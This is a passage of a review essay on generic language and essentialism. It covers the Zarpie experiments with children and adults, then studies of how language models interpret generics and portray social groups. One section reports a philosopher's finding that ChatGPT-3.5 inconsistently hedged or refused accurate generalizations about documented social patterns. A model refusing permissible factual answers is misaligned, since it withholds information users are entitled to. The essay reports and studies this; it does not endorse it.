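To capture this, Zhang and colleagues imagine a speaker who wants the listener to know which features are linked. The speaker gives each possible sentence a score for how well it would inform a literal listener, and then chooses between the sentences with probabilities that depend on the scores:

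*P*(sentence) ∝ exp(*β* × score)

The number *β* sets how strictly the speaker follows the scores, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 20. If eating flowers is linked to Zarpies, the generic scores 1 because it would leave a literal listener certain of the link, while the specific sentence scores 0.5 because it would leave the listener at even odds. The speaker prefers the generic by *e*<sup>20</sup> to *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to 1. If eating flowers is not linked to Zarpies, the generic scores 0 because it would mislead the listener, while the specific sentence still scores 0.5, so the speaker prefers the specific sentence by the same ratio. A listener who understands how this speaker chooses can therefore treat "This Zarpie eats flowers" as nearly a denial that Zarpies in general eat flowers, and count it as tails.

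We can simplify the model by ignoring that tiny chance of a badly chosen sentence. Suppose the listener starts with no idea of θ, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *g* generics and *s* specific sentences about different features, the average of the listener's estimates is

mean of θ = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *s* + 2)

With no sentences this is 1/2. Sixteen generics raise it to 17/18, or .94, and sixteen specific sentences lower it to 1/18, or .06.

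The listener can use θ to guess how many Zarpies have a new feature. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80 percent of Zarpies have any given linked feature and 10 percent have any given unlinked one. The listener should then expect the share of Zarpies with the new feature to be .8 × θ + .1 × (1 − θ), using the mean of θ.

| What the listener has heard | Mean of θ | Expected share of Zarpies with a new feature |
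|---|---|---|
| 16 generics | .94 | .76 |
| Nothing | .50 | .45 |
| 16 specific sentences | .06 | .14 |

After hearing generic sentences about Zarpies, a listener who sees one Zarpie painting their hands yellow should guess that about three-quarters of Zarpies do it, even though none of the sentences mentioned hands or paint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the order of these predictions on 284 American adults. One group watched a narrated version of the picture book with generics, another watched a version with specific sentences, and a third saw no book. Everyone then estimated what percentage of Zarpies had each of sixteen new features. As predicted, estimates were highest after generics and lowest after specific sentences, but the differences were much smaller than in the table. By the study's estimates, someone who would have answered 45 percent without the book would have answered about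 54 percent after the generics and 34 percent after the specific sentences. Zhang and colleagues chose the prevalences of linked and unlinked features in their own version of the model to fit participants' answers, so the experiment supports the predicted order better than any particular size of difference.

The team had not preregistered this experiment. The two books also had different titles, "All About Zarpies" and "Look at this Zarpie!", which may themselves have affected how alike people thought Zarpies were. In April 2026 the team ran a preregistered replication without book covers and with the sentences in random order. The 444 adults whose answers they analysed showed the same pattern. In the replication, the person who would have answered 45 percent would have answered about 59 percent after generics and 35 percent after specific sentences.

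Specific sentences lowered people's estimates, and this drop made up slightly more than half of the gap between generics and specific sentences (measured in log-odds) in the first of these two experiments, and about two-fifths in the replication. The older experiments mostly compared generics with specific sentences, so some of the apparent effect of "Zarpies eat flowers" on children may be an effect of hearing "this Zarpie" sixteen times. But the gap was measured in adults' estimates of how common a feature is, and the split could be different for children's beliefs about birth.

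The model represents whether features go with a kind, but not birth, internal makeup, causes or an essence. A listener who followed it exactly would generalize freely about Zarpies but have no basis for predicting whether a Zarpie baby raised elsewhere would eat flowers. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They suggest that people may assume some unknown essence explains the likeness among members of a group when they have no other explanation, but their study doesn't test whether people do.

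Generics can make a group seem more uniform than it is, even when no one holds essentialist beliefs about it. Rhodes and colleagues give an example from American politics. People told that 25 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans support affirmative action will accept the sentence "Democrats support affirmative action", though most would reject "Most Democrats support affirmative action". Yet people who hear a new generic tend to assume that the feature is true of many members of the group. So one person can say the sentence because 25 percent of Democrats support the policy, and a listener can conclude that the share is much closer to a majority.

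### A Vawnsie baby in America

To find out whether children go from thinking a group's members are alike to thinking they share an essence, researchers have to measure the two beliefs separately. Noyes and Keil (2020) did this in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, with 240 American children aged four to nine. The children heard sixteen generics about an invented people called Vawnsies. The generics were about biology for half the children (such as that Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk) and about culture for the rest (such as that Vawnsies believe fish talk to God).

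One set of questions measured whether children thought of Vawnsies as a kind. For example, a child would see a Vawnsie with freckled feet and say whether he had freckles because he was a Vawnsie. Children agreed with such explanations 87 percent of the time, but much less often when the experimenter had mentioned the feature about only one individual. Even the four- and five-year-olds made this distinction.

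The other questions were a version of the switched-at-birth task. A Vawnsie woman has a baby, an American woman raises it, and the child being tested says whether the baby will have each Vawnsie feature when it is older. If generics make children essentialize a group, most should say yes. Across all ages, children said yes 65 percent of the time for biological features and 27 percent for cultural ones. The four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish between the two types of feature and said yes 38 percent of the time, which is reliably below half. Although they thought that Vawnsies were a kind, they mostly expected the baby to turn out like the Americans around it. By six or seven, the figures were 69 percent for biological features and 23 percent for cultural ones.

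Noyes and Keil conclude that children have no built-in tendency to assume that a kind has an essence. The youngest children's answers are good evidence for this, because an early essentialist bias should have been strongest in them. They probably understood the question, since Gelman and Wellman's four-year-olds mostly expected a calf raised by pigs to moo.

But the study can't show that generics had no effect on beliefs about birth. Every child heard generics about Vawnsies, and the birth questions had no comparison group who had heard the same features in specific sentences. If such a group had said yes only 20 percent of the time, for example, generics would have made the four-year-olds considerably more essentialist, even though they said yes no more than half the time.

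The difference between 69 and 23 percent among the older children may reflect what six-year-olds know about freckles and food more than what they believe about Vawnsies. A child can think that freckles run in families and that a love of red flowers doesn't without having any theory about the group. This explanation would still be a problem for the essentialist account, because a strong belief in a Vawnsie nature should have made the cultural features seem inborn too.

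Noyes and Keil's 2019 experiments on adults support the same conclusion. Generics increased essentialist beliefs only when they described biological features. When the features were neutral, adults took the category to be a kind but did not essentialize it more, whether it contained animals, tools or people.

### Giants and elves

Another way to separate likeness from essence is to give children a different reason for the likeness. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2020), in *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, told 223 children aged three to eight about Zarpies, who talk loudly, look up as they walk and sleep in tall trees, and Lollies, who talk quietly, look down and sleep in caves. One group of children heard plain generics and another heard specific sentences. A third group heard the generics and also learned that Zarpies live in the land of giants and look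 up to spot them, while Lollies live in the land of elves and look down to avoid stepping on them.

The comparison between the first two groups may matter most here because it has the control that the Vawnsie study lacked. Children who heard plain generics extended new features to more Zarpies than children who heard specific sentences did. But they were no more likely to expect a Zarpie baby raised by Lollies to take after its birth mother, or to explain a new feature by something internal. In this experiment, generics made Zarpies seem more alike without making their features seem more inborn, as we would expect if listeners followed the model of coherence.

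The internal explanations are the weaker half of this evidence. Vasilyeva and colleagues counted an answer as internal if it mentioned a preference, such as that Zarpies like rainbow hair. A child who says that someone painted her hair because she likes it is giving an ordinary reason for an action, and may not be thinking about Zarpie nature. The birth question provides stronger evidence, and the two groups answered it almost identically.

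Children who knew about the giants and elves expected the baby to take after its birth mother less often than either of the other groups did, yet they generalized new features as widely as children who had heard plain generics. This is a clear case of high inductive potential with weaker essentialism. The result is partly built into the story, because the birth questions included looking up or down while walking, and the children had just learned that this depends on who lives nearby.

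Their explanations of new features are more informative. Nobody had told the children why Zarpies paint sparkling stripes on their hair, but many in this group linked it to the giants, suggesting for instance that the stripes help the giants see Zarpies and avoid stepping on them. Children aged six to eight gave explanations involving the giants much more often than internal ones, while younger children gave both about equally often. The older children treated the giants as a shared cause of features that nobody had explained to them, much as an essentialist would treat a Zarpie nature.

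Adults can also see a group's features as products of its position in society, as *Structural thinking about social categories* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020) describes across three studies with 281 participants. Structural and essentialist thinking can lead to different generalizations when someone leaves their group's usual surroundings, as when a Zarpie moves away from the giants.

Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025), in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, gave participants generics about either invented groups or real ones, such as Mexican immigrants, and sometimes added a structural explanation. The explanation reduced essentialist readings for the invented groups but slightly increased them for the real ones. Perhaps people who already hold a stereotype mainly notice that the generic confirms it, and give less weight to the explanation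 that follows. So a sentence about discrimination or poverty may not work in the same way as the explanations about giants and elves.

### When the content points the other way

Evidence from sentences that openly contradict essentialism also supports the essentialist side. Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment by Benitez, Leshin and Rhodes (2022) in which some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it, while others heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. The children who heard the generics later saw Zarpies as a more coherent group, but also as a more innate and inflexible one.

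This result and the experiment with giants can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Vasilyeva and colleagues showed that adding an outside cause to generics weakens essentialism. Benitez and colleagues showed that generic wording still strengthens it when an outside cause is already in place. Rhodes and colleagues add that a giant is easier for a child to think about than a custom, and that even four-year-olds can use an outside cause if it is simple and easy to see. However, plain generics had no effect on answers to Vasilyeva and colleagues' birth question, which is still hard to reconcile with the other findings.

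Conversations at home show a similar pattern. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (2026) studied 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Parents' use of generics predicted essentialist beliefs in their children, even when the generics went against stereotypes, as in "girls play football". This result is harder to interpret than an experiment because parents who think of gender as a deep division may use more generics and also buy different toys, and their children could learn these beliefs from the toys.

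Another experiment in Rhodes and colleagues' review suggests that generics have an effect the model of coherence leaves out. Some children heard one speaker say that Zarpies have striped hair and another reply that they don't. Others heard the second speaker reply that only *this* Zarpie has striped hair. In both cases, one speaker linked striped hair to Zarpies and the other rejected the link, so a listener who only counted linked features should end up with about the same θ. But children formed more essentialist beliefs in the first case, where both speakers talked about Zarpies in general. They seem to have learned something just from hearing both speakers treat Zarpies as a group one can generalize about.

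Even so, they may not have come to believe that the group has an essence. Rhodes and colleagues now divide essentialism into two assumptions. The first is that a category is a natural kind, with strict boundaries and unseen similarities among its members. The second is that an underlying cause, such as blood or genes, makes members what they are and passes from parents to children. They argue that it is a mistake to dismiss the effect of generics after testing only one part of essentialism, but they also say it is an open question whether generics promote the first assumption more consistently than the second.

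That brings them fairly close to Noyes and Keil, who would agree about kinds but wouldn't call the first assumption essentialism. Shapira and colleagues' other experiment shows how much the conclusion depends on how essentialism is defined. They had participants rate invented groups on ten dimensions of essentialism and concluded that generics promote it broadly. Participants saw the groups as natural kinds with high inductive potential, and that potential is what the critics say generics teach.

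Essentialists can still claim that generic wording sometimes makes a group's features seem inborn and unchangeable, and that for young children it may do so whatever the sentence is about. Their best evidence is the experiment on painted hair. Critics can claim that generics raise inductive potential more reliably than they raise belief in an essence, and that both children and adults can accept a generic while attributing the group's features to its surroundings. On present evidence the critics' claim is safer, particularly for adults. An experiment on young children could reduce the disagreement by pairing each type of feature (biological, cultural and neutral) with a generic sentence, a specific sentence or no sentence, and reporting the answers about birth separately.

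## What language models infer from generic sentences

Someone who reads "Zarpies eat flowers" can infer that a good many Zarpies eat flowers. They may also infer that Zarpies are alike in other ways, so that if one paints its hands yellow, others probably do too. And they may infer why Zarpies are alike, for example because they are born that way. A reader could be sure that every Zarpie eats flowers without expecting Zarpies to share anything else or, like the children who heard about the giants, could expect them to share a lot because of where they live.

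The Zarpie experiments suggest that generics lead people to expect members of a group to be alike more reliably than they strengthen beliefs about birth or inner causes. Research on language models has mostly examined what models infer about how common the stated property is, which is surprisingly hard to work out from a generic.

### Ducks, lions and mosquitoes

A listener can't turn a generic sentence into a percentage with a fixed rule such as "more than half". People accept "ducks lay eggs", although most ducks are male or too young to lay. They accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", though more lions are male than have manes. They reject "Canadians are right-handed", though most Canadians are, and accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", though fewer than 1 percent do.

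Part of the explanation is that people also care how well a property distinguishes a kind from others. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022) asked people how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100, and how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 to 3. Other people rated how acceptable the generic was, also from −3 to 3. For sentences that describe a feature, the ratings fitted this formula:

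*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is acceptability, *P* is how common the property is, and *C* is how distinctive it is. If *C* is 0, raising *P* from 5 to 90 raises the sentence's score from −1.61, a rejection, to 1.79. If *C* is 2, the sentence is mildly acceptable when *P* is 5, with a score of 0.61, and its score reaches 2.31 when *P* is 90. For example, *P* is low and *C* is high for "mosquitoes carry malaria", because few mosquitoes carry malaria but an insect that carries it is almost certainly a mosquito.

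Another explanation, which the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposed in 2008, is that people need only a few cases to accept a generic about something dangerous or otherwise striking. The evidence for this is mixed. Hermans and colleagues found in 2026 that danger affected people's judgments only when the property was moderately common.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the factors that explain people's judgments of generic sentences also explain those of twelve models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Acceptance depended on a trade-off between how common a property was and how distinctive it was, much as it does for people, though less clearly. The models were also more likely to accept a sentence when the property seemed characteristic of the kind, and most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even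 though most Canadians are. They could identify striking properties but were no more likely to accept a sentence when the property was striking. The strongest influence on acceptance was whether the model judged the sentence to be factually true.

A model that rates "ducks lay eggs" can compare the sentence with what it has learned about ducks. When it reads that Zarpies eat flowers, it knows nothing else about Zarpies and has to infer what they are like from the sentence. People infer more from a new generic than they need to accept a familiar one, as with "Democrats support affirmative action". Abassy and colleagues measured only when models accept a generic, so we need other studies to find out what models infer from one.

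### From "ducks" to "all ducks"

People often accept "all ducks lay eggs" as well, even though male ducks don't. Psychologists call this tendency to treat a generic as a statement about all members of a group "generic overgeneralization". Ralethe and Buys reported it in language models in 2022, and Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues found it again in 2024 in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, but both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

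In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested the slide more systematically. They gave 28 models problems in default reasoning, which means drawing a sensible conclusion that you would give up if you learned more. For example, if birds fly and Tweety is a bird, you can conclude that Tweety flies, until you learn that Tweety is a penguin. On fifteen uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus answered 97 percent of the questions correctly and several versions of GPT-4 about 90 percent. A few models scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

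The researchers then asked the models whether the conclusion follows deductively, with no room for exceptions. If all cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, Chuck must be cute. The generic "cats are cute" doesn't guarantee this, because it allows for some ugly cats. On average, the 28 models answered "yes" about 75 percent of the time, with or without "all".

This looks like overgeneralization, but Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that some models may just say "yes" to any plausible conclusion. The models did not say "yes" to everything. When the prompt said that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, they declined 87 percent of the time to conclude that Tweety flies. They were also more cautious when the prompt contained an exception. When told that heavy blocks are on the table but that one heavy block isn't, they denied 61 percent of the time that another heavy block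 must be on the table. Perhaps the models treat a generic as "all" mainly when nothing in the prompt indicates that exceptions exist.

Reasoning step by step often lowered accuracy. The drop averaged 11 points among models that had scored above 75 percent, and in some of the written reasoning, models treated a single exception as refuting the generic sentence. However, the newest of these models date from 2024, and two versions of GPT-4o improved when they reasoned step by step, so newer models may not have this weakness.

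Half of the problems used invented kinds. In one, the researchers told the models that Zarpies live in the ocean and that Sue is a Zarpie, then asked whether Sue lives in the ocean. The answers closely followed those for real kinds, so the models weren't simply recalling facts about dogs and birds. But the question was about a property the models had already been given. To learn whether the models would infer that Zarpies are alike in other ways, the researchers would have had to ask, for example, whether Sue likes the same food as another Zarpie.

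### The quantifier that fits best

Asking a model a question may reveal how it has learned to answer questions more than how it handles generics. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, avoided this by measuring how well a model predicts words. They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and checked which one made the rest of the sentence least surprising to the model. The surprisal of the *n* words or parts of words that state the property is

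*H* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | everything before it)

In "tigers have stripes", only the surprisal of the word "stripes" counts. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.30 after "all tigers have", 0.20 after "most tigers have" and 0.05 after "some tigers have". The surprisals are then 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0, so "all" fits best because its surprisal is lowest.

The team applied this to 970 generics that people had written on websites and Reddit, using three Mistral models. "All" and "most" were each the best fit about 40 percent of the time, and "some" about 18 percent. Most of the "some" sentences, such as "plastics bind heavy metals", were not striking. Weak generics are therefore fairly common in ordinary writing, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is a less typical example of them than the philosophical literature might suggest.

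Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues read the large share for "all" as a sign of overgeneralization. It might be, but some generics, such as "beetles are insects", are true of every member, and the team had not separated these from the rest. The method also shows which quantifier goes most naturally with a property in text, which may not be what the generic means. In *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers compared thousands of sentences and argued that generics don't express a quantity at all, which would make "all" at best the nearest paraphrase.

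The method gave its most worrying results for stereotypes. The team collected 504 sentences about real and invented groups, such as "craguils are murderers" and "corriards are warm and hospitable". The word that fitted best was usually "all" for negative sentences and "most" for positive ones. When a negative sentence began with "people who are" instead, "some" became the most common choice for real groups, but "all" remained the most common for invented ones. A version of the model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions chose "all" less often for real groups, but still chose it often for invented groups with bad traits.

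The invented groups are the better test, because no model was trained on text about craguils. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suggest that "all" fits because murder is a striking property, as Leslie's theory would predict. The later finding that models give striking properties no special weight when they judge generics makes this less likely, though the two studies measured different things. A simpler possibility is that people who write such sentences about a group tend to write "all of them are murderers" and seldom use "most". The models would then have learned how prejudiced people phrase these claims, without inferring that every craguil is a murderer.

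The team also treats "all" as a sign of essentialism, but "all" is evidence only about how common the stated property is. It doesn't show what a model would expect of a craguil baby raised elsewhere.

### Statins and gossip

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people. They took eighteen one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, nine from psychology and nine from biomedicine. One biomedical conclusion was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and one from psychology was that people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners to talk about themselves. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests that". Every participant saw all eighteen conclusions, six in each form.

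The human participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, including 136 in psychology and 65 in biomedicine. They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also rated how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions through the companies' websites, with memory turned off, and collected fifty sets of answers from each.

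Laypeople rated generics as applying more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Both models gave even higher ratings than laypeople, contrary to the study's prediction that laypeople would give the highest.

| Difference from laypeople's ratings of generics | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
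| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Peters and colleagues present these as differences for generics, but their analysis of all three forms together gave almost the same figures. The table may show averages over the three forms. If so, the gaps in how widely generics apply would be smaller, especially for psychologists.

The models seem to have treated the findings as more trustworthy than laypeople did, however the findings were worded. They did not overrate generics in particular. If they had, the gap between their ratings and laypeople's should have been largest for generics and smaller for more careful wording. Instead, the gap was wider for past-tense sentences than for generics, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 points for DeepSeek, and about the same for hedged sentences as for generics.

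That trust may sometimes be justified. DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings often mentioned related research, and training on a large medical literature gives a model good grounds for treating the finding about statins as widely true. The researchers didn't measure how familiar people were with each finding. They also acknowledge that a high rating could mean either that the rater took the sentence as a broad claim or that the rater believed the claim.

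At the end, participants chose the best wording for a significant result of medium size. Only 6 percent of the people who made a choice picked the bare generic, and 64 percent picked "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52 percent of the time. DeepSeek picked it only 4 percent of the time, although it had rated findings as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had. We can therefore infer little from a model's ratings about how often it will write broad claims. ChatGPT-5's preference matters in practice because laypeople who read its summaries will tend to interpret its generics more broadly than the scientists who did the research would.

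Like the other studies, this one measures only judgments about the stated property. A rating of 5 for the sentence about gossip means that the sentence applies to all people. It doesn't imply that people are alike in other ways, or that human nature causes them to misjudge gossip.

### Because they are airplanes

*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026; first presented in 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest, in research on models and generics, to addressing why members of a category are alike. Airplanes have wings and carry passengers, but only the wings seem to be part of being an airplane. To measure this difference, the researchers had 84 people rate, from −3 to 3, how true it was that airplanes have wings, and then how true it was that airplanes have wings *because they are airplanes*.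 Adding the reason lowered the rating for wings only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from language, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammar. A model might appear to have learned it when it has only learned that more airplanes have wings than have passengers, so Hu and colleagues controlled for how common people thought each property was. They estimated six older models' judgments from the similarity between each model's representations of, for example, "airplanes" and "have wings". With the control, the distinction largely disappeared in these models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could instead answer the same questions as people. GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's separated them clearly. Both models answered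 the same questions about the same 208 sentences, so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 isn't due to a change of method.

This is good evidence that a model can learn more from text than how common a property is. It doesn't show a belief in essences, though, because airplanes need wings to fly, and people can explain the wings without imagining a hidden airplane nature. "Because they are airplanes" is also as ambiguous as "because it is a Zarpie". GPT-4 had already learned about airplanes, so the experiment can't show what it would infer from generics about an unfamiliar group.

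### When chatbots avoid generics

Companies also train chatbots to be careful about what they write about groups of people, which can hide what a model infers. In *How should AI talk about us?* (*AI & Society*), the philosopher Tiffany Zhu (2026) examined how ChatGPT-3.5 handled generics such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs". It inconsistently hedged or refused them, including some about well-documented social patterns, such as women's greater risk of being attacked when walking alone at night. Zhu objects that such caution can make answers less accurate and keep people from learning important truths about society.

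Zhu offers a case study without a dataset, and ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, so we can't tell how often it refused or whether current chatbots do the same. Zhu's proposal, which doesn't depend on this, is to let chatbots use generics about social groups if they add clarifications, including how widely the generic applies. A chatbot that says "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" might add a rough percentage and a reminder that many immigrants don't.

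A percentage would correct a reader's estimate of how common low-wage work is among immigrants, but it might not change the belief that such work is in their nature. Explaining the cause could even backfire, as it did slightly in Shapira and colleagues' experiment with real groups. The clarifications would be worth testing on readers, with separate questions about numbers and causes, before a company adopted such a policy.

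This caution makes it hard for researchers to tell what a model has inferred. A chatbot that declines to say how many immigrants work in low-wage jobs may have drawn no conclusion, or it may have drawn one and learned not to state it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left social groups out of their main problems partly for this reason.

### Reading the Zarpie book to a model

A limited search found no study that gives language models the Zarpie sentences and then tests what they infer about properties the sentences don't mention. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) comes close. It builds on work by Susan Gelman's group to study how language constrains the inductive inferences models make. Its title suggests that it compares generics with statements about "all" and "some", whereas the Zarpie experiments compare a generic with a sentence about one individual.

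The experiment would be easy to run. A researcher would make up a group with a new name, since Zarpies probably appear in models' training data, and write prompts for three conditions. Prompts in the first condition would contain sixteen generics, such as "Morvits sleep in trees". Prompts in the second would give the same sixteen facts as specific sentences, each about a different individual, such as "This Morvit sleeps in a tree". Prompts in the third would state only that Morvits are a group of people. In every condition, the researcher would then describe one Morvit with a new feature, such as yellow hands, and ask the model what percentage of Morvits have it.

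The condition without sentences matters because specific sentences may lower a model's estimates, as they lowered people's. If a model answered 60 percent after generics, 35 percent after specific sentences and 59 percent with no sentences, the generics would have raised its estimate by only one percentage point.

The model should also estimate how common one of the stated features is, and predict whether a Morvit baby raised by another people will grow up with Morvit features. Some of these should be features that the sentences never mentioned. Each question should go in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Compared with a group the model has read nothing about, generics should then have different effects depending on what it infers:

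| What the model infers from generics | Estimate for a stated feature | Estimate for a new feature | Chance that the baby takes after its birth mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the stated features are common | rises | no change | no change |
| That Morvits are alike | rises | rises | no change |
| That Morvits share an inborn nature | rises | rises | rises |

If only the first two estimates rose, the model would be behaving like Zhang and colleagues' mathematical listener, which learns that Morvits are worth generalizing about but not why. The model would not necessarily differ from people. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues describe several recent studies that cast doubt on a special link between generics and essentialism in human readers. A rise in the last column would be more interesting, but the researcher would still have to rule out that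 the model expects any child to resemble its birth mother. One way is to repeat the question for habits that children usually pick up from whoever raises them, such as table manners.

The researcher should use many invented groups and include animals as well as people, because a chatbot that has learned to be careful about human groups may give cautious answers about Morvits too. Comparing the chatbot with the pretrained model it was made from would show whether the caution came from later training. The researcher could also put the sentences in the training text instead of the prompt, as Sobotka and colleagues did with bisder and ruper. That would test more directly whether generics in pretraining teach a model that a group's members are alike.

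## Whether models treat groups of people as natural and uniform

Chatbots often avoid generalizing about groups such as immigrants, so researchers have looked for other ways to study how models represent real groups of people. Most of their measures come from psychology. In *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000) collected ratings of forty social categories on nine elements of essentialism and found that the elements formed two independent dimensions. These were naturalness, the belief that a group's boundaries are natural and fixed, and cohesiveness, the belief that its members are much alike.

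Most people would probably see left-handers as a natural group whose members have little else in common, and the monks of a strict order as very alike but not a natural group. It is therefore consistent to deny that a group is natural while treating its members as uniform. Naturalness is better evidence of essentialism than uniformity is, because uniformity is close to inductive potential (how much can be inferred about members from their membership), which climbers also have.

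A model may portray a group as natural or uniform because it has something like a belief about the group's nature. It may instead have learned how people write about the group, including their prejudices, without any view of why its members are alike. Or it may tend to produce typical text, which makes everyone it describes sound much the same.

### What models state about naturalness

The most direct approach is to give a model the questionnaire that psychologists give people. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias in GPT-4*, Xu, Manasreh and Zhou (2024) planned to have GPT-4 rate social categories on six items from 1 to 9, with higher ratings meaning more essentialism. *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias*, a student symposium abstract from Xu's group, reports the results, comparing 150 responses from GPT-4 with those of 161 people in the United States. GPT-4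 scored lower than people on race, nationality and social class. It scored much higher than people on religion, for both naturalness and cohesiveness. The abstract doesn't give the scores themselves or any result for gender, the fifth domain.

GPT-4's high score for the cohesiveness of religions doesn't necessarily reflect essentialism, since members of a religion share doctrines and practices. The high score for naturalness is more surprising, because people can convert. The low scores on race may reflect training data written by scientists who reject biological races, or later training to treat the subject carefully. The 150 responses all come from one model, so they measure how stable its answers are rather than how much 150 independent people would agree.

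To study what models write when nobody asks for their views, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, collected 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" and "Why are men so" from OpenAI models between GPT-2 and GPT-5. A separate language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each completion implied various claims, including that a group's characteristics come from biology or nature.

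| Prompts about | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-5, told to continue the sentence naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | .30 | .54 | .19 |
| Women | .25 | .51 | .20 |

These essentialism scores peak at GPT-4 and then fall. Wyer and colleagues offer them only as supporting evidence because, on their stereotype measure, the scorer gave scores so close to the top of its range that they barely differed between conditions. The essentialism averages are lower, but they come from the same unreliable scorer.

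The scorer also assessed only the 16 percent of completions in which another program had found a mention of some identity, and the researchers had excluded general words such as "women" and "men". The score for a completion of "Women can" is therefore about another group that the completion mentions, such as Muslims or lesbians, rather than women in general. GPT-4's completions were more than twice as likely as GPT-3's or GPT-5's to mention such a group.

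One common topic in GPT-4's completions also had keywords including "cannot", "limited", "defined" and "generalized", which suggests that many of these sentences rejected generalizations. If the scorer sometimes mistook rejecting a claim about nature for making one, that would inflate the score. The peak at GPT-4 is too uncertain to count as evidence that this model was more essentialist than the others.

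Newer models still attribute stereotyped traits to men and women. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares them with people in the United States, whose ratings of the two genders differed by 0.98 standard deviations. In English, Claude and GPT models showed a gap at least that large, while Gemini's was 0.80. This is evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes, but someone can attribute a trait to women without thinking that women are born with it.

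### How alike the portraits are

People tend to see members of low-status social groups as more alike than members of high-status groups, and members of low-status groups often see their own group this way too. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested ChatGPT for a similar tendency, which they call homogeneity bias. They asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts about each group in each of thirteen formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles.

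To compare the texts, they used BERT to turn each one into a list of numbers. We can think of each list as the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meaning and wording tend to produce arrows that point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* measures how closely the directions match:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

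The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For example, the arrows for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96. The arrows for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Five hundred texts make 124,750 pairs, and the average similarity over all the pairs measures how alike the texts are.

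On this measure, texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and had a hero who overcame stereotypes. The results for race held up when Lee and colleagues turned the texts into numbers in six other ways. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and among Asian and White Americans the direction of this gender difference depended on the measure.

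GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority. This only partly explains why its texts about minorities were more alike than its texts about White Americans, because the difference remained when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only the other texts. They suggest that the training text may describe White Americans more often and in more varied ways, or may describe minorities through a few stereotyped traits. In either case, the model would be reproducing how people write about these groups.

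The prompts may also have contributed. When someone asks for a story about "an African American man", they imply that his race matters to the story, and a human writer might also write about prejudice. The study included no human writers for comparison. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. In nearly every model and language it covers, texts were more alike when the prompt stated a culture than when it only implied one, although the difference was tiny in English.

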